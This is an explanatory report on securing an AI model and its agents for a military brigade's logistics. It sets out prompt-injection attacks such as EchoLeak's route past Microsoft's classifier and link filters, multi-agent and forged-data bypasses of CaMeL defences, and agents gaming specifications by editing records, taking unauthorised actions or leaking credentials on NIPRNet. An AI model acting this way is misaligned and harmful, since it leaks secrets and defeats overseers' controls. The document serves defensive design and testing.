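The brigade knows who writes its battalion reports, so it can protect them with a *digital signature*. The sender's terminal computes a short code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver checks the code with a matching public key. If anybody changes "20 hours" to "200 hours" on the way, the check fails. Including the time in the signed message prevents an enemy from passing off yesterday's report as today's. NSA and its partners recommend signing trusted data and every later revision of it, and keeping a signed log that people can add to but not rewrite, so that no one person can alter the record unnoticed. They wrote much of this with training data in mind, but a fuel report needs the same protection.

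The main difficulty with signing data is managing the keys. Every terminal needs a key, and somebody has to cancel it within minutes when a vehicle goes missing. Until then, whoever holds the captured terminal can send false data with a valid signature. Signatures also don't catch mistakes, such as a clerk typing an extra zero.

A simple program can catch some of these by comparing each report with the last. The agencies' rule of thumb is that slow change in the data a model receives is more likely to be *drift*, the world's ordinary movement away from the training data, while abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. The rule is useful but easy to misuse. One of the agencies' own examples of drift, a feed that switches from miles to kilometres, happens overnight. A patient enemy can make an attack look like drift by changing a figure by 2% a day. A battalion that has just lost its fuel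 to a missile will also report an abrupt change, and its commander urgently needs that report. The program should therefore flag an odd figure so that someone can check it by phone, but still pass it on.

### Why a language model can't keep data and instructions apart

Nobody in the brigade knows who wrote the news story saying the bridge is closed. Publishers can attach *content credentials*, a signed record of where an item came from and who edited it, but NSA and its partners point out that the record doesn't show whether the content is true. For material collected from the web, they suggest trusting an item only when it appears on many sites. That advice concerns training data and works less well for news, because news sites copy one another. Ten reports of a closed bridge may all come from one person's message.

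The story may also contain an instruction meant for the model. Databases once had a similar weakness, *SQL injection*, in which a badly written website ran commands that an attacker typed into a form. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately.

A language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text and has no built-in way to tell them apart, because it only predicts the next fragment from the text so far. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. Developers can put markers around untrusted text to make attacks less likely to work, but the markers are part of the same stream. David C thinks that prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection mostly has, and that a language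 model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

Microsoft (2025), describing its own practice, distinguishes *probabilistic* defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from *deterministic* ones, which guarantee by design that a particular attack fails even if the model follows the hostile text. Markers, extra training and filters for suspicious wording are all probabilistic.

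Filters can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a filter called PIGuard in front of DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a strong recent model. The filter cut the success rate of a standard set of attacks from under 10% to zero, but the model's success at ordinary tasks fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, a loss of about four in ten of the tasks it could otherwise do. Attacks that the researchers' own tool generated against the filter still worked 8.2% of the time. These results cover one filter on one model, and a better filter may interfere less with the model's work.

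The same researchers found that attacks work better when the user leaves more to the model. On banking tasks with an older model and no defence, their attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user had left open what to do and 13.9% when the user had spelled everything out. They warn that the groups were small, but making requests specific is easy. "Is the bridge at the crossing open?" is safer than "Deal with whatever has come in overnight".

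### EchoLeak and what retrieval puts side by side

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best-documented case of what can go wrong when retrieval puts outside text beside internal files. Copilot answers employees' questions from their own emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal internal information by sending an employee one email, even if the employee never clicked on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, the retrieval step could fetch the email along with internal files. The model acted on text in the email and put internal information into its answer in a form that the employee's software sent out automatically while displaying the answer.

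Microsoft had several safeguards: a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter on outgoing links, and a list of addresses that the display was allowed to contact. The attack got through a gap in each. The last gap was an approved Microsoft service that forwarded requests to other addresses, so the information got out even though the list of approved addresses was correct.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, and both made it public on 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US government's vulnerability database rated it at 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*). Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call it the first real-world exploit of its kind. The flaw was in a real product, but only the researchers are known to have exploited it, and Microsoft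 found no sign that anyone had attacked its customers. The case is good evidence that such an attack can work against a well-defended commercial product, but it doesn't show how often attackers try.

EchoLeak needed text from an outsider, access to internal information and a way to send that information out. The brigade's assistant has all three: the news feed, the logistics database and the clerk's gateway to the haulage firm. Removing any one of them stops the leak, but the function lost depends on which one is removed. Microsoft's remedies reportedly included an option to keep Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts, and Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot may then ignore relevant information. If the brigade never lets news and stock records into the same request, the assistant can no longer connect the flooded bridge with the battalion that is short of fuel. That connection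 was the most useful thing it produced on the night of the flood, and the officer would have to make it herself from two separate summaries.

Where the assistant runs also affects whether anyone would notice a data leak. In 2025, researchers found a flaw related to EchoLeak in a ChatGPT research tool. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw, but the outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's own network monitoring might not have detected it. The brigade has an advantage because everything its two local servers send crosses a network it can monitor.

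A false story passes through a news feed once, but if someone files it in the store of reference documents, retrieval may fetch it for months. The assistant can also file it. If the brigade saves each six-hourly summary and the assistant consults the last one when writing the next, a planted claim about a bridge comes back as an internal document on the secret network. Software should therefore attach a record of origin to each passage, including passages the model wrote. If the assistant reads the store with the access rights of the person who asked, instead of its own wide access, a hostile text can reach less.

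### Designs that separate commands from content

The most developed deterministic defence is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) clearly explains how CaMeL works. Suppose the officer asks the assistant to check the bridge and, if it is closed, to draft a request for hired tankers.

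1. A *privileged* model reads only her request. It writes a plan in the form of a short program: fetch the news about the bridge, find out whether it is open, closed or unclear, and if closed, look up the need for tankers and draft the request.
2. A *quarantined* model, which has no access to any tools, reads the news story and returns one of the three words.
3. Ordinary software runs the plan. It tags every value with where it came from and who may read it, and before each step that acts on something it checks the tags against written rules.

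A sentence hidden in the story reaches only the quarantined model. It can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model wrote the plan without seeing the story. The tags deal with cases where the steps are right but their contents are wrong. Stock figures are tagged as readable only by brigade staff, so a rule stops them from going into a message to the haulage firm. An ordinary *sandbox*, which limits what a program can connect to, can't do this. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits email also permits a plausible email containing secrets.

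CaMeL does not protect against false information. If the story falsely reports that the bridge is open, the quarantined model returns "open" and the plan proceeds as written, using that answer.

The test results agree about security but disagree about how much task performance is lost. Most come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, banking and travel tasks while some of the material it reads contains attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks at comparable task performance. In a later rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%), compared with 59 for the researchers' own system. The researchers had an interest in their own system doing better and had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the comparison, so 30% may be too low. Zero successes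 in 629 attacks is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.5%, which an attacker with 50 tries a day could still exploit. CaMeL's design is a better reason to trust it, because it doesn't rely on the model recognising an attack.

CaMeL can't complete some tasks because it writes its plan before it reads the data. For example, "Do what division's latest message asks" is a normal order in a headquarters, but no one can write the steps for it without opening the message. CaMeL can follow branches already in its plan but can't add new ones based on what it reads. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that the plans are written in Python, and some features of that programming language make it difficult to prove in advance where information will flow.

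Several groups extended the design in 2026. Nikolaou and colleagues, two of whom work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, built CaMeLoT, which checks the entire plan before any step runs. CaMeL tests each action when it comes up, so a long plan may fail at its last step for lack of an approval. CaMeLoT draws a diagram of every path the plan could take and searches for one that breaks a rule, such as "no request leaves before an officer has approved it". If it finds one, it sends that path to the privileged model, which tries again. To simplify loops, the diagram includes some paths that could never happen, so CaMeLoT will reject some safe plans.

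Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that several agents, each with CaMeL, are not secure together. In their experiment, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for job applicants' details and then asked a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a hostile instruction, which the database agent and the coordinator both correctly treated as data. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and also sent the applicants' details to an outside address. The brigade could create the same flaw by buying a news summariser from one supplier and a request writer from another.

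Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels. On a benchmark they built from AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Protecting the agents individually produced most of the gain, so the remaining 0.2% matters mainly to a buyer whose enemy will look for that gap. The loss in completed tasks shrank as the underlying models improved and was modest for the strongest, which is another reason to doubt that a brigade would get 29 in 97 from a current model.

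Many defences that separate instructions from data are also vulnerable to forged data. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, forged data that an agent trusts, such as the name of a message's sender, instead of injecting instructions. Against strong defences that held the success rate of ordinary injected instructions to between 0.0% and 0.7%, forged data succeeded up to 50% of the time. In the brigade, part of a news story could pass for a battalion report. The model shouldn't decide who sent what. The software that receives each item can record its source in a separate field that the text can't alter.

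### Conclusions more sensitive than their sources

Sensitive information can also leave the system through the assistant's answers. Suppose a supply sergeant asks which battalion can't move before Thursday. The assistant checks fuel stocks, spare parts on order, tanker bookings and the night's reports, all of which he is allowed to read, and names the battalion. None of those records contained the answer, and an enemy planner would want it more than any of them. Garrett Lee of Broadcom imagined a readiness forecast that raises the same problem. According to MeriTalk, he advises also protecting the "insights we don't even know our data could reveal".

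Labels miss the sensitivity that comes from combining documents, because people label each document separately. Twenty documents can form more than a million combinations, too many to label in advance. A clerk could always have combined the documents by hand, but that took hours and some skill, whereas a user can now do it by asking the model one question.

The general rule from NSA and its partners is that an AI system's output should have the same classification as its input. When the inputs have several levels, the cautious reading is that the output takes the highest one. This is a sensible minimum, but it can set the level too low or too high. The answer about the battalion may deserve a higher level than anything that went into it. Meanwhile, every draft that touches the secret database becomes secret, including the request for hired tankers, which is useless unless it leaves the secret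 network. When a rule makes routine work impossible, clerks tend to get around it by retyping documents.

The brigade can test whether the assistant reveals dangerous conclusions. Its intelligence officer lists the 20 facts an enemy would most like to know, and a colleague tries to get each one from the assistant using an ordinary account. If any attempt succeeds, the brigade can let fewer people ask questions that span all the battalions, but it can't ban those questions because the logistics officer needs the answers every day. If the results show that the assistant's output has become more sensitive than its approval assumed, DoD lets the authorising official decide whether to re-categorise the system.

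Training a model on classified records would make the data harder to protect. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* described a plan to do this in accredited data centres, beginning with a trial on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. When an assistant retrieves a stock record, the record stays in a database that applies access rules to each reader. Training would spread the record's content through the model's weights, which have no such rules, and the NSA and its partners warn that attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from a model's outputs. The whole model would therefore need the same protection as the most sensitive data it was trained on.

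### The Pentagon's classification pilot

The highest-level rule works only if the labels on the inputs are right, and many aren't. An Air Force notice in August 2026 described hundreds of officials classifying information with outdated programs, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. On 5 October Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary, ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools from the Air Force. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, a limited version must be running within 180 days, by early April 2027. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions, which first set how secret a piece of information is. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls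 out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported the rollout on 24 November.

Better labels would help the brigade. If ACME consistently marks road conditions as unclassified and stock figures as secret, and gives its reasons, software can apply the rules about who may read what. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) cites Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, as saying that automation could reduce both over- and under-classification, and that over-classification keeps information from allies who need it.

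He also listed the risks, starting with mistakes being made faster. If the tools gave only one page in a thousand too low a classification, the paper backlog alone would yield 140,000 such pages. Allies who receive more information sooner may protect it less well, so an adversary could get from them what it can't get from US systems. Faster declassification also gives an adversary more harmless pieces of information to combine and infer something sensitive.

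Public accounts describe ACME as a tool for documents and data. It would presumably check the supply sergeant's records one at a time and find nothing wrong, because the sensitive answer doesn't exist until the assistant writes it. The department could extend ACME to check such answers as they appear, but someone would first have to specify which combinations of information are sensitive. ACME would also be an AI component that reads other people's text, so a document's author might try to influence the label ACME gives it. The Pentagon did not immediately answer Lawrence's questions about which models the pilot would use.

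### Moving information between networks

In the brigade, news and model updates move up to the secret network, and tanker requests move down from it. Moving data up doesn't threaten secrecy, because nobody on the secret network learns anything they shouldn't. It is the dangerous direction for accuracy, though, because anonymous text gets past the inspection device and reaches people and programs that normally treat what they receive as reliable.

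The brigade can narrow the upward channel. On the unclassified side, a program or a clerk reduces each story to a short form with a place from the brigade's own list, a status of open, closed or unclear, a time and a source. Only the form crosses to the classified side. A hidden sentence can't get through a status field that accepts only those three words. The brigade loses everything that doesn't fit the form, such as a local reporter's remark that crowds are gathering near the fuel depot. It can keep the full stories on an unclassified screen in the command post if it can spare someone to read them.

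The same method works downwards. At present the assistant drafts emails of any length, so one email could contain the brigade's whole stock list. Suppose a form replaces the email and accepts only a number of tankers from 1 to 20, one of ten pick-up points and one of the next seven days. That allows 20 × 10 × 7 = 1,400 different messages. A hijacked model could still, in principle, use the form to convey one fuel figure to the nearest percent, which takes only about 100 different messages. Microsoft makes the same point about tools in general, noting that even the choice between acting and not acting can pass on one piece of information. But the form reduces the leak from a full inventory to a single number, and the officer has a fair chance of noticing a request for 17 tankers at the wrong crossroads. The drawback is that the clerk has to telephone the firm whenever a driver needs directions.

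Before approving a request, she should consider what it reveals both alone and together with earlier requests. One request for four tankers on Tuesday reveals little, but anyone who reads the firm's mailbox could use ten requests over three weeks to work out roughly where the brigade is, how fast it burns fuel and when it is preparing to move. To hide these patterns, the brigade could order at regular intervals, or through a depot that serves several units, and accept that some tankers will bring more fuel than it needs.

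More software may also have access to the mailbox than when the brigade signed the contract. MeriTalk relays a case from Brandon Dixon, a security executive, in which a hospitality company's personnel staff uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after the app, which the company had approved, gained an AI feature that it had not. The haulage firm's email provider could add an AI assistant next month, and that assistant would read the tanker requests together with messages from strangers. The brigade can ask for notice of such changes, but it should fill in the form as if the enemy will see it.

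## Limiting what AI agents can reach and do

The tanker form limits what a hijacked assistant can send to the haulage firm, and the officer still reads each request before the clerk sends it. Suppose the brigade wants the assistant to send some requests itself, because on busy nights its drafts wait an hour or more for her to read them. The assistant's mistakes, and anything a hostile text makes it do, would then take effect before anyone in the headquarters saw them. So the brigade has to decide what the assistant may reach and do without her. Giving it somebody's login is the quickest way to set it up, but also the most dangerous.

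### What an agent inherits with a person's login

Suppose the installer gives the assistant the logistics officer's username and password. She can read and change every stock record, order convoys, send email and approve her own section's requests. On most nights she uses only a few of these permissions, and her training and the threat of punishment keep her from misusing the others. The assistant would have all the same permissions without those restraints. *Agentic AI will break security models built for human users*, from the advisory firm ADAPT, gives the example of a finance agent that inherits broad access and alters suppliers' records because someone has tampered with its inputs. The company in the example designed the role for a person, assuming that person would interpret the context before acting.

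An agent also works faster than anyone can supervise it. A dishonest clerk copying 2,000 stock records by hand, at ten seconds each, would need about five and a half hours, and a colleague might notice. A program with the same login might need a minute. Because the assistant reads news from strangers while it holds the officer's permissions, a sentence planted in that news could make it use any of them, an attack called prompt injection. The database's log would record the assistant's actions under her name.

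Agents can also do harm without an attacker. In August 2026, after an agent behaved unexpectedly, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, warned that agents may find loopholes that technically achieve an objective but conflict with what the user wanted. This is called *specification gaming*. For example, an assistant told to keep every battalion's recorded fuel stocks above 24 hours' supply could meet the target by editing the records. Several AI laboratories disclosed in 2026 that their agents had taken unauthorised actions, in some cases against outside organisations.

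### The NIPRNet case

On 29 October 2026, WIRED reported that a contractor working for Accenture had linked a Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software. *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the allegations, which came from unnamed sources. Several intelligence agencies used the system, which ran on NIPRNet and held controlled unclassified information. The contractor gave the agent login credentials so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. The agent ran on the network for two months and appears to have sent the credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website, which WIRED did not name.

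Accenture said an independent investigation had found the allegations "to be without merit" and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations. It did not name the investigators. According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, Accenture did not make clear whether it was denying that the connection and the transmission happened. The Pentagon said it does not comment on the status of its networks.

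There is no public evidence that an attacker used the credentials, and WIRED reported no sign that hackers had reached a classified system. TechRadar's *It’s 100 percent a national security threat* calls the credential leak "confirmed", but the other accounts say only that it appears to have happened. All of these accounts rely on WIRED's reporting, so they don't independently corroborate the allegations. A brigade can still check its own system against each failure the sources describe.

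The agent allegedly had no account of its own and used the contractor's login, which gave it administrative access and let it bypass the controls in the normal login process. If the agent had had a separate account, an administrator could have let it write code in a test area but denied it administrative rights over a system that intelligence agencies were using. A person would then have had to set up the servers, which would have been less convenient for the contractor.

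The agent also needed the internet to work, and the data apparently got out despite NIPRNet's guarded gateways. NIST had flagged the website as high-risk because of a flaw that could let attackers slip instructions to a coding agent and steal credentials, but a NIST warning doesn't block traffic until someone turns it into a gateway rule. If the gateway had allowed only approved addresses, it would have stopped the transmission even if nobody had heard of the site. A strict list would also have stopped the agent's ordinary traffic, since Claude Code with a personal account normally sends what it reads to a model on outside servers. Any controlled information the agent handled therefore probably left the network too, even if the website never received anything.

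It is unclear whether the contractor broke a ban on the tool. The Pentagon currently bars its staff from using Claude because of the supply chain designation made in March. The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* dates the incident only to "earlier this year", so the agent's two months on the network may have begun before the ban. A personal account would be a problem in any case, because neither the employer nor the department can set limits on it, see what it does or shut it off. Anthropic's usage policy tells users not to bypass security controls without authorisation, but a policy can't stop a program from starting. Software on the contractor's computer that allows only approved programs to run could have blocked the agent.

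Nobody identified the agent for two months. Under a shared login, the system's records would list the agent's actions and the contractor's under one name, so a monitor would have to tell them apart by other signs, such as commands arriving at all hours or faster than a person could type. The shared name also makes the clean-up harder. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker who teaches at the security firm IANS, told WIRED that code could run normally on NIPRNet but do something malicious on the secret network, where staff often move tools after testing them. Anyone trying to rule that out would first have to work out which code the agent wrote, then reread all of it.

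WIRED's sources said Accenture did not at first report the incident to the government, and its staff did not treat it as urgent. A defence procurement clause gives contractors 72 hours to report certain incidents, but IBTimes UK notes that nobody has publicly established whether it applied. Matt Triner, who founded an IT consultancy in Washington, said an incident like this would need to be reported, but contractors may fear losing contracts if they disclose breaches. Accenture has nearly $605 million in contracts with the department. Even if the company did nothing wrong, prompt reporting matters because it lets the department cancel the credentials and look for intruders on other systems that accept them.

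### Giving the assistant its own permissions

The main official advice on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with NSA, CISA and the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It groups the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. The agencies tell organisations to introduce agents in stages and to avoid giving them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data. TechInformed reports that they also advise starting with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

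The brigade's assistant doesn't easily meet that last condition because the stock records are secret. The guidance isn't binding, so the brigade can go ahead, but it should start with the request that would do the least harm if it went wrong, which is probably the drone flight. The flight uses the brigade's own equipment and sends no information outside, and the crew can cancel it until launch. If that works for a few weeks, the assistant could move on to fuel convoys. Hired tankers should come last, if at all.

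#### A separate identity

The assistant already queries the database through its own service account. It should send requests under that identity too, so that other systems can tell it apart from the people it works for. When a person asks it for something, it should present both identities, and the database should allow only what both may do. For example, if the supply sergeant may read all of one battalion's records and the assistant may read every battalion's fuel figures, a request he makes through the assistant should return only that battalion's fuel figures. According to ADAPT, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends credentials that identify both the agent and the user. No user asks for the six-hourly summary, so it needs its own small set of permissions.

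Each agent's separate identity needs an owner, and someone has to close it when the agent is retired. GenAI.mil has hundreds of thousands of agents, far too many to manage by hand. In February, the draft NIST paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on the problem. NIST used the draft to ask industry and government how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The draft drew over 600 formal responses, and a conference talk in November covered NIST's next steps (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). For now, the brigade has to write its own rules.

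#### Short-lived credentials

A *short-lived credential* is a code that a server issues for one task and that stops working after, say, 15 minutes, whereas a password works until someone changes it. If the contractor's agent had held only such codes, any it sent to the website would have stopped working within 15 minutes. The business publication New Business recommends using temporary credentials where possible and withdrawing extra access when a task ends.

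Short-lived codes protect much less against a hijacked assistant, which can keep requesting new ones while its task continues. They also make the assistant dependent on the server that issues them. The brigade should keep that server in the command post, because an enemy could jam the link to a distant one.

#### Read-only access by default

The account should start with read-only access, so that the assistant can't edit the stock figures to meet a fuel target, whether as its own shortcut or because of a planted story. Read-only access doesn't protect secrets, since an attacker who wants the figures only needs the assistant to read them. Limiting how many records the account can read helps with that. If a summary needs about 30 records and the account can read at most 60 an hour, copying 2,000 records takes more than 33 hours, which gives somebody time to notice. The officer may have to raise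 the limit on a night when the whole brigade moves.

#### A list of permitted actions

It is safer for the installer to list what the assistant may do than what it must never do, because nobody can foresee every harmful action. Ordinary software would then refuse everything not on the list. The brigade's list might let the assistant only request a drone flight, order fuel from the brigade's supply company, and request hired tankers. Each request or order would have fixed fields like those on the tanker form.

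The list of permitted actions is only as strict as its broadest entry, and an entry like "send an email" or "run a program" would allow nearly anything. This makes a coding agent much harder to limit than the assistant, because its job is to write and run programs that nobody has seen before. The practical answer is to give the coding agent a separate computer for testing, with no credentials for the live system, and have a person review the code before it moves to the live system.

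#### Blocked outbound connections

The assistant's servers need to reach the logistics database, the systems that receive its requests and its log storage, and the network should refuse all other connections. Somebody also has to check what each approved destination passes on, because the EchoLeak attack sent data out through an approved service. A strict rule will break things that nobody thought of, such as a program that checks for updates, and staff will ask for exceptions. Each exception should have an expiry date so that it doesn't stay in place after it is no longer needed.

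#### Approval for steps that nobody can undo

The officer's time is limited, so the brigade should use it for actions that are hard to reverse. Sending a fuel convoy is partly reversible. The supply company can turn the convoy round with some disruption, but a convoy on a flooded road could cause one of the losses on the brigade's list.

| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the records a task needs | Automatic, up to 60 an hour | The summaries depend on it |
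| Request a drone flight | Automatic, up to two a night | The crew can cancel it until launch |
| Order fuel from the supply company | Sent after a 30-minute hold if a drone has checked the road that night; otherwise the officer approves | A battalion with 20 hours of fuel can wait half an hour |
| Request hired tankers | The officer approves | Nobody can recall a message from the firm's mailbox |
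| Change stock records or its own permissions | Never | No task requires it |

The officer can cancel the order during the 30-minute hold, but if she is busy, it goes out. A hold is therefore weaker than requiring her approval, and the brigade should use it only where another check, here the drone's, already guards against the worst mistake.

#### Logs the agent cannot alter

Each action should leave a record of who asked for it, what the assistant read beforehand, what it did and who approved it. Ordinary software should write the record, because a hijacked model could misreport its actions. The log should be stored on another machine, where the assistant's account can't change or delete it. An agent with administrative access, like the one in the NIPRNet allegations, might be able to erase a log on its own machine. A complete log will contain many of the brigade's secrets, so it needs the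 same protection as the database.

### Army Cyber Command's agents

US Army Cyber Command is giving agents wider permissions in a similar way, but on live military networks. Its Task Force Lexington, which has about ten people, started in April 2026 and builds agents for specific jobs, such as data engineer or host analyst. By August the command had 17 teams of agents searching the Pentagon's network for intruders every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. The command's head, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said it had avoided the leading commercial models, partly because of their cost.

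US Army Cyber Command treats each agent like a new human operator, which has to qualify for its job before it gets a mission (TechRadar's *US Army's AI agents are learning real cyber jobs*). Eubank said in October that the agents train and work in a sandbox, and that the command has gradually let them onto the Army's part of the network. He called them "basic" and said that because of this "they're only allowed to do so much", according to The Vanguard USA. Each team of agents checks in daily with human operators, who correct and retrain the agents as needed (MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*). A governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised (Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). So far a person has stayed involved in all the work, but the command aims to loosen the limits step by step.

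This follows the joint guidance on stages and supervision, and it improves on the situation in the NIPRNet allegations, where one contractor apparently decided alone what an agent could do. But the comparison with a new recruit has limits. A soldier changes little in the month after qualifying, but retraining can change an agent in ways that nobody intended, so the agent should qualify again each time it is retrained. Unlike two soldiers, two agents built on the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so a flaw in one could affect all 17 teams.

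Eubank also said that none of the agents had strayed, which is encouraging but doesn't settle how far to loosen the limits. If each of the 17 teams had checked in once a day for 60 days, that would be 1,020 check-ins without a problem. At 95% confidence, the true rate of problems could still be as high as 0.3% per check-in, or about one every 20 days across all the teams. The record also comes mostly from ordinary days, and an agent that behaves well on ordinary material may misbehave when it reads text planted by an enemy.

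The next step is to let agents respond to attacks. Under Project Griffin, the Army planned to give contracts to two companies, chosen from 108 submissions, for agents that act on threats without needing a person to step in at once. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, said its existing monitoring system, Panoptic Junction, already detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90%. For an agent that acts on such detections, the number of false alarms matters at least as much. Suppose 100 of a million events on a network are malicious, and the system catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in 100 of the agent's actions would hit a real attack if it acted on every alarm. If each action cut a computer off the network, the agent could do more damage than the intruders.

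The Army hasn't decided which responses to allow. Eubank asked, "are we as humans ready to let the agent actually take action?" Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, the deputy chief of staff for networks, argued for hurrying because adversaries attack at machine speed while the Army defends at human speed. That is a good reason to automate responses that an operator can reverse in seconds, such as blocking one outside address for ten minutes, but a much weaker reason to let an agent reconfigure a radio network that troops are using.

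### What human approval can and can't stop

Official advice relies heavily on people to catch what the other limits miss. The joint guidance keeps human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. In August, the Australian agency also advised having a person review, approve and monitor what agents do.

An officer's approval can stop requests that no fixed rule would. A request for four tankers at an approved crossroads on Thursday passes every check on the form, but the officer may remember that the battalion left that crossroads this morning. An attacker who hijacks the assistant with hidden text also has to get past the officer, who doesn't read that text and knows about the brigade partly from conversations the attacker can't alter.

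But she can do this only for a limited number of requests. Eubank said that an agent could do in two days work that took an analytics support officer six months, or about 125 working days. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, a person needs 12.5 days to check what the agent produced in two, so the command would need about six checkers for every agent. One checker could keep up only by spending less than a minute on work that would have taken a person an hour. Eubank's figure is a single, perhaps flattering, example, but even if the real speed-up is five times smaller, the checker has under five minutes for each hour of human work. People checking that quickly will mostly read samples and summaries.

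A high volume of drafts also makes *automation bias*, or over-reliance on a machine's output, more dangerous. Suppose the assistant sends the officer 200 drafts a night and one in 1,000 is corrupt. She sees a corrupt draft about every five nights, after approving roughly 1,000 good ones. Checking all 200 properly, at three minutes each, would take ten hours, which is longer than an eight-hour shift. If only drafts involving hired tankers or convoys on unchecked roads need her approval, she might get 12 a night, which would take 36 minutes to check.

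Approvers also need the skill to judge what they approve, which many of the digital escorts on Microsoft's Pentagon work lacked. Some were former military personnel with little coding experience who were paid barely above the minimum wage (ProPublica's *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers*). Army Cyber Command has an advantage because the people who check its agents also do the same kind of work. That advantage may shrink if new operators only check agents and never learn to do the work themselves.

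In the press accounts, Eubank gave no figure for how many mistakes the daily checks catch, but the brigade can measure this itself. Once or twice a week, the operations officer can slip a deliberately faulty draft into the queue, such as a tanker request for a place the battalion has left, while software blocks it from going out even if the reviewing officer approves it. If she catches 18 out of 20, her true rate is probably between 68% and 99%, which is a wide range but better than assuming she catches everything. If she misses half, the brigade should reduce the number of drafts she reads and show each claim's source and time beside it before blaming her.

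The person who approves an agent's requests must also be free to refuse them. *New Business* recommends naming the people responsible for an agent before connecting it to real systems, and giving them the power and incentive to intervene. A commander who asks every morning why the fuel requests were late gives the approver an incentive to approve them.

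## Testing the assembled system against an adversary

The faulty drafts that the operations officer slips into the queue test one person at one step. An enemy could combine several actions, for example by planting a news story, jamming a radio link and waiting until an officer is near the end of a night shift. To learn whether the battalions would still get their fuel, somebody has to attack the assembled system and watch what happens to the convoys. Such exercises are expensive, so the brigade should first learn what it can from cheaper tests.

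### What each level of test can show

When the engineers traced how a hostile news story could cause stock figures to reach the haulage firm, they guessed three probabilities. They put the chance that the story gets past the feed's filters at 0.4, the chance that the model follows the instruction hidden in it at 0.2, and the chance that the officer and clerk let the draft go out at 0.3. They can replace these guesses with measurements, using a different kind of test for each.

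| What the testers attack | What they can measure | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | How often it follows a hostile document or misreads an altered image | Whether an attacker could get that input to the model, and what harm would follow |
| The model with its software, on a copy of the system | Which inputs get through, what the assistant then looks up, and whether the limits on its account hold | How tired people, bad weather or a jammed link change the outcome |
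| The whole system, in an exercise | What happens to the mission | How often rare failures occur, because there are few runs |

Testing the model alone would measure the 0.2, and engineers could run thousands of documents through the model overnight and again after every update. To measure the 0.4, they need a copy of the inspection device, the feed and the assistant, with invented records in the database. Only an exercise with real officers can measure the 0.3, because it depends on how carefully they read at four in the morning.

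The testers should send the same hostile stories through all the steps. Suppose one story in ten is so well made that it passes each step with probability 0.9, and the rest pass each step with probability 0.1. Three separate tests would each find an average pass rate of 18%, and multiplying them gives 0.18³, or about 0.6%. The true figure is

0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.074

or 7.4%, nearly 13 times as high, because the stories that fool the filter are the same ones that fool the officer.

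*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that most testers examine only the model, and proposes that teams with several kinds of expertise examine the whole system as well. It does not include an experiment comparing the two approaches.

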